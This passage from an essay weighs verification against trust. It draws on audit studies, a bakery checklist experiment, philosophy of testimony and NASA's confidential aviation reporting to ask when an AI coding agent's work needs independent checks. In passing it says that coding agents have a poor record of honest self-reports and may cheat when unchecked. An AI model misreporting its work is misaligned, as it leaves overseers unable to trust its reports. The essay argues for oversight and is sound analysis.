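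The participants were mostly students working in 90-second rounds, so the experiment can't show the effects of years of monitoring. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite three meta-analyses of automated monitoring at work, which found more stress but no consistent gain in performance. They also cite evidence that the hidden harm disappears when people see the monitoring as legitimate.

Moderate enforcement may be worse than weak enforcement. In experiments on contracts, Bohnet, Frey and Huck found that people kept their promises when enforcement was strong or weak, but not when it was in between. When enforcement is weak, people deal only with partners they have reason to trust, so people benefit from being honest. A moderate chance of enforcement makes them less careful about whom they deal with, but isn't enough to stop cheating.

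These results concern what a check communicates, which depends on its design. None of them requires a checker to take the builder's word. An editor who asks one author for patient data is accusing him of something, but *Anaesthesia* asked every author whose trial went to peer review. If a shop owner installs a till for all her staff, her most loyal cashier has little reason to feel singled out, but he would have reason to if she searched his bag. Checking the finished work also leaves a builder free to choose how to do it, while a minimum or a rule about procedure limits that freedom.

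Some good people will leave rather than work under even a well-designed check. All of this evidence concerns human workers. It bears on how an AI developer should audit its engineers, but it gives no reason to expect that an AI agent will work less carefully because somebody tests its code.

### When the paperwork replaces the work

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made a different complaint in *The Audit Society* (1997). An auditor can't watch every nurse, teacher or police officer, so she checks whether the organisation has a system for controlling its own work. The organisation then has a reason to produce written procedures, targets and signed forms. Power called the results "rituals of verification". They reassure outsiders, but an organisation can pass the audit without doing its job well.

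Power described two ways auditing can go wrong. Sometimes a separate office produces the records while everyone else carries on as before, so the audit adds cost without changing the work. In other organisations the audit does change the work, and people do whatever the forms measure. Power's case rests mainly on argument and on British institutions, not on measured losses, so it doesn't establish how common either failure is.

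The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a similar complaint in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, arguing that public servants had to account to regulators and inspectors in excessive and sometimes irrelevant detail. On BBC Radio 4's *Taking Issue* (2002), a former inspector defended the culture of accountability against her criticism.

In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill says that audit is still worth having if it supports trustworthy behaviour and gives outsiders evidence for deciding whom to trust. An audit that increases trust in people who don't deserve it is worse than useless. On this view, increasing trust is the wrong aim, because a swindler also wants people to trust him.

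This agrees with the case for verification, but adds that the people who rely on the evidence must be able to use it, which experts tend to forget. School league tables are easy to read, but O'Neill points out that ranking schools by exam passes assumes a given grade means the same in every subject. Institutional accounts may be more accurate, but few parents could learn much from them. She also objects to box-ticking in medicine, where "people are watching the boxes and not the patient."

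O'Neill's historical argument is weaker. She notes that polls showed trust declining in the decades when accountability increased, and suspects that accountability was the wrong remedy. But scandals could have caused both trends, and she accepts that some of the distrust was a response to real malpractice. She calls for research on whether particular systems of accountability improve behaviour, which she thinks would be more useful than further polls.

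A German bakery chain with 145 stores later took part in an experiment of this kind. Its staff had to record when they took bread out of the oven and whether they had smiled at customers. In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2024) asked workers and managers which checklists took the most time for the least benefit. The company then removed two of the worst checklists in a randomly chosen half of its stores.

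Sales in those stores rose by 2.7%. Food waste and theft did not increase, and undercover shoppers gave the stores similar scores. Far fewer store managers left, but more unskilled workers did, perhaps because those workers had found the structure helpful. The extra sales don't seem to have come from the time saved. Workers reported more trust and commitment, which fits Frey's theory.

Before the experiment, regional managers predicted which of their stores would do better without the lists, choosing about half. Sales rose by 5% in those stores and not at all in the others. Friebel and colleagues say that their estimates across all stores are somewhat noisy. Afterwards the company abolished one list, which staff regarded as demeaning, and brought back the other because it helped the shifts coordinate.

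The company gave up two sets of self-reports, but it kept verifying through sales records, stock counts and undercover shoppers, which don't depend on what the staff write down. A worker who ticks a box to say that she smiled is making a self-report, which she can fake with no effort. Much of the paperwork that Power and O'Neill criticise is also easy to fake, so it would hardly slow down a dishonest person, though it takes up a lot of honest people's time.

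### Can anyone know much without trust?

Some philosophers think the principle is impossible to follow. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), John Hardwig considers a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them had the time or the expertise to do the whole experiment, so each relied on what the others reported. If scientists know the result at all, Hardwig argues, they know it by trusting one another. Whether that trust is justified depends on their colleagues' honesty as well as competence, so character seems to matter.

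He doesn't think replication or peer review removes the problem. Researchers rarely repeat an experiment exactly, and referees usually take the data as given. Carlisle's experience at *Anaesthesia* supports him, because false data mostly went undetected until the journal asked for the spreadsheets.

Hume held in his essay on miracles that people are entitled to believe a witness only because experience has taught them how often witnesses tell the truth. His contemporary Thomas Reid disagreed, arguing in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people are born with a tendency to speak the truth and a matching tendency to believe what others say. If belief in testimony came from experience, Reid wrote, small children, who have the least experience, would be the hardest people to fool.

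Reid has a strong case about how people learn. A child who refused to believe her parents until she had checked their track record could not learn what words mean, and no adult has checked more than a tiny fraction of what she has been told. Even the experience Hume appeals to is mostly other people's, which we learn about through testimony.

But the dispute makes little difference to a customer judging a builder's report. On Hume's view, she should look at the record, and coding agents have a poor one. On Reid's view, she may start by believing the report, but Reid also said that experience teaches adults to limit their credulity. That lesson clearly applies to a builder who gains from being believed. Hume and Reid would disagree more about a stranger who gives directions to the station and has no reason to lie.

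Hardwig's example is harder to answer because the physicists can't check everything, but they can still arrange their work so that a false result requires more than one dishonest person. In 2010, a few members of the teams searching for gravitational waves secretly added a fake signal to the detectors' data. Their colleagues found it and prepared a paper before learning that it was a test. The test showed that the search could find a signal without anyone having to vouch for the analysts, though it didn't show that everyone was honest.

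The principle requires only that the builder's honesty stay out of the trusted base. It would be in serious trouble if it ruled out trusting anyone at all, but somebody else's honesty will often remain in the base. A reader of the 99-author paper can't meet even this requirement if she has no access to the data and no other team has repeated the experiment. She then has to rely on the authors' character and record, or suspend judgement. The same goes for an anthropologist's account of a village that nobody else has visited. Hardwig therefore shows that the principle can't be applied to a good deal of what people know, but he gives no reason to rely on a builder's character where a check is available.

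### What only the pilot knows

Sometimes the builder is the only person who knows what went wrong, and he won't say so if he expects to be punished for it. American aviation learned this from a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

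The FAA invited pilots to report safety incidents, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it therefore handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since and has received well over a million reports.

Analysts at NASA read each report, may phone the pilot with questions, and then remove the details that identify him. He gets back a slip proving that he filed it. If the FAA learns of the incident another way, it can still find that he broke a rule, but it will generally waive the fine or suspension. The waiver applies only if he filed within ten days, the violation was unintentional, and he had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

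These terms change what the pilot gains and loses by telling the truth. A pilot who drifts to the wrong altitude may be the only person who knows that he was exhausted or that the chart confused him. Reporting this takes him a little time, and the slip he gets back could save his licence. Nobody will approve or reject anything based on what he writes, so he has little reason to make himself look good. Developers who reward an AI agent's honest report separately from its work are trying to create the same conditions.

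The reports would be poor evidence for certifying an aircraft, for much the same reasons. They are voluntary, so 50 reports about one model and ten about another may only mean that the first model's pilots are more willing to file them. A lack of reports would not show that an aircraft is safe. NASA doesn't verify most of the accounts, and once it has removed the names, a regulator can't question the witness. And if approval depended on the reports, manufacturers and airlines would have a reason to discourage pilots from filing them.

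In late 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, a few American pilots reported to the system that the aircraft's nose had dropped unexpectedly soon after they engaged the autopilot. One captain complained that the flight manual was badly inadequate, and the original manual had indeed not explained MCAS. But MCAS operates only when the autopilot is off, so it could not have caused the reported drops. Investigators could use such reports to decide what to examine, but they still had to examine the aircraft.

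A regulator can therefore have both confidential reports and hard checks, provided it keeps them separate. If it punishes people for what they report about themselves, they soon stop reporting. It also can't substitute reports for inspections, because reports leave out the faults that nobody noticed or wanted to mention.

### When is a check not worth its cost?

Even a check that offends nobody takes time. Friebel and colleagues give a simple way to weigh this. Let *p* be the probability of a problem, *k* the cost if it goes uncorrected, and *m* the share of problems that the check catches and solves. Let *c* be the direct cost of checking and *θ* the indirect cost, such as resentment. The check is worth making if

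*m* × *p* × *k* > *c* + *θ*

Suppose an AI agent renames a customer's holiday photos and has a 10% chance of getting some names wrong. Fixing them later would cost her $3 worth of time, and checking the folder now would cost $4. Even a perfect check saves only 0.10 × $3 = $0.30 on average, so she should trust the agent and skip the check.

If the same mistake would destroy the only copies, which she values at $2,000, a check beforehand that catches 90% of errors is worth $180. She may do better to copy the photos to another disk first, which might cost $1 and would make almost any mistake easy to undo. It is often easier to make an error reversible than to detect it in advance.

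However, an error is easy to fix only if someone notices it before it does damage. In the failed agent runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the first visible sign of trouble usually came well after the decisive mistake. A customer who plans to fix problems as they appear should account for the work the agent will build on them before anyone notices.

Friebel and colleagues treat the probability *p* as fixed, which is reasonable for forgetfulness but not for cheating. Suppose a check costs $5, an uncorrected problem costs $100, and a customer who has always checked finds problems in 2% of jobs. The check seems to save only $2 per job, so she stops. If builders notice and the rate rises to 20%, each skipped check now costs her $20 on average. She needs to know how builders behave when they don't expect to be checked, which she can't learn from her own records.

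Whoever makes the decision should also be the one who suffers if it is wrong. Volkswagen's customers had little reason to measure their own exhaust, because other people breathed most of it. A self-report is not safe to accept when *k* is small for the buyer and large for everyone else.

Checking can also distort the work by favouring whatever is easy to check. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite studies in which people did better at the monitored part of a job and worse at the rest. An online experiment with 693 workers shows how this can happen. The workers had to extract information from 20 photographs of lacrosse matches, and they could skip any they declared unreadable. Some workers then learned that they would lose their pay if they skipped more than eight, but nobody checked the information they entered.

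These workers got about 5.5% fewer photographs right than they would have without the rule. The loss was 20.5% for the hardest third of the photographs, with no clear loss for the easiest third. It was concentrated among workers who had put in the most time before the rule existed. As a check, the rule worked almost exactly backwards, because it penalised people for admitting that they couldn't read a photograph and paid those who typed in nonsense. Checking a few random entries against the photographs would have tested the work itself.

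Better checks only partly solve this problem, because some qualities are hard to test. A customer can use a hidden test to check whether a program gives the right output, but not whether another programmer will be able to understand the code in five years. If she rewards only correct output, she will probably get code that is harder to understand. Where such qualities matter, she can have an experienced programmer read some of the code, though good reviewers may disagree. She can also make part of the builder's pay independent of any test, and accept that she is relying on his pride in the work for what she can't check.
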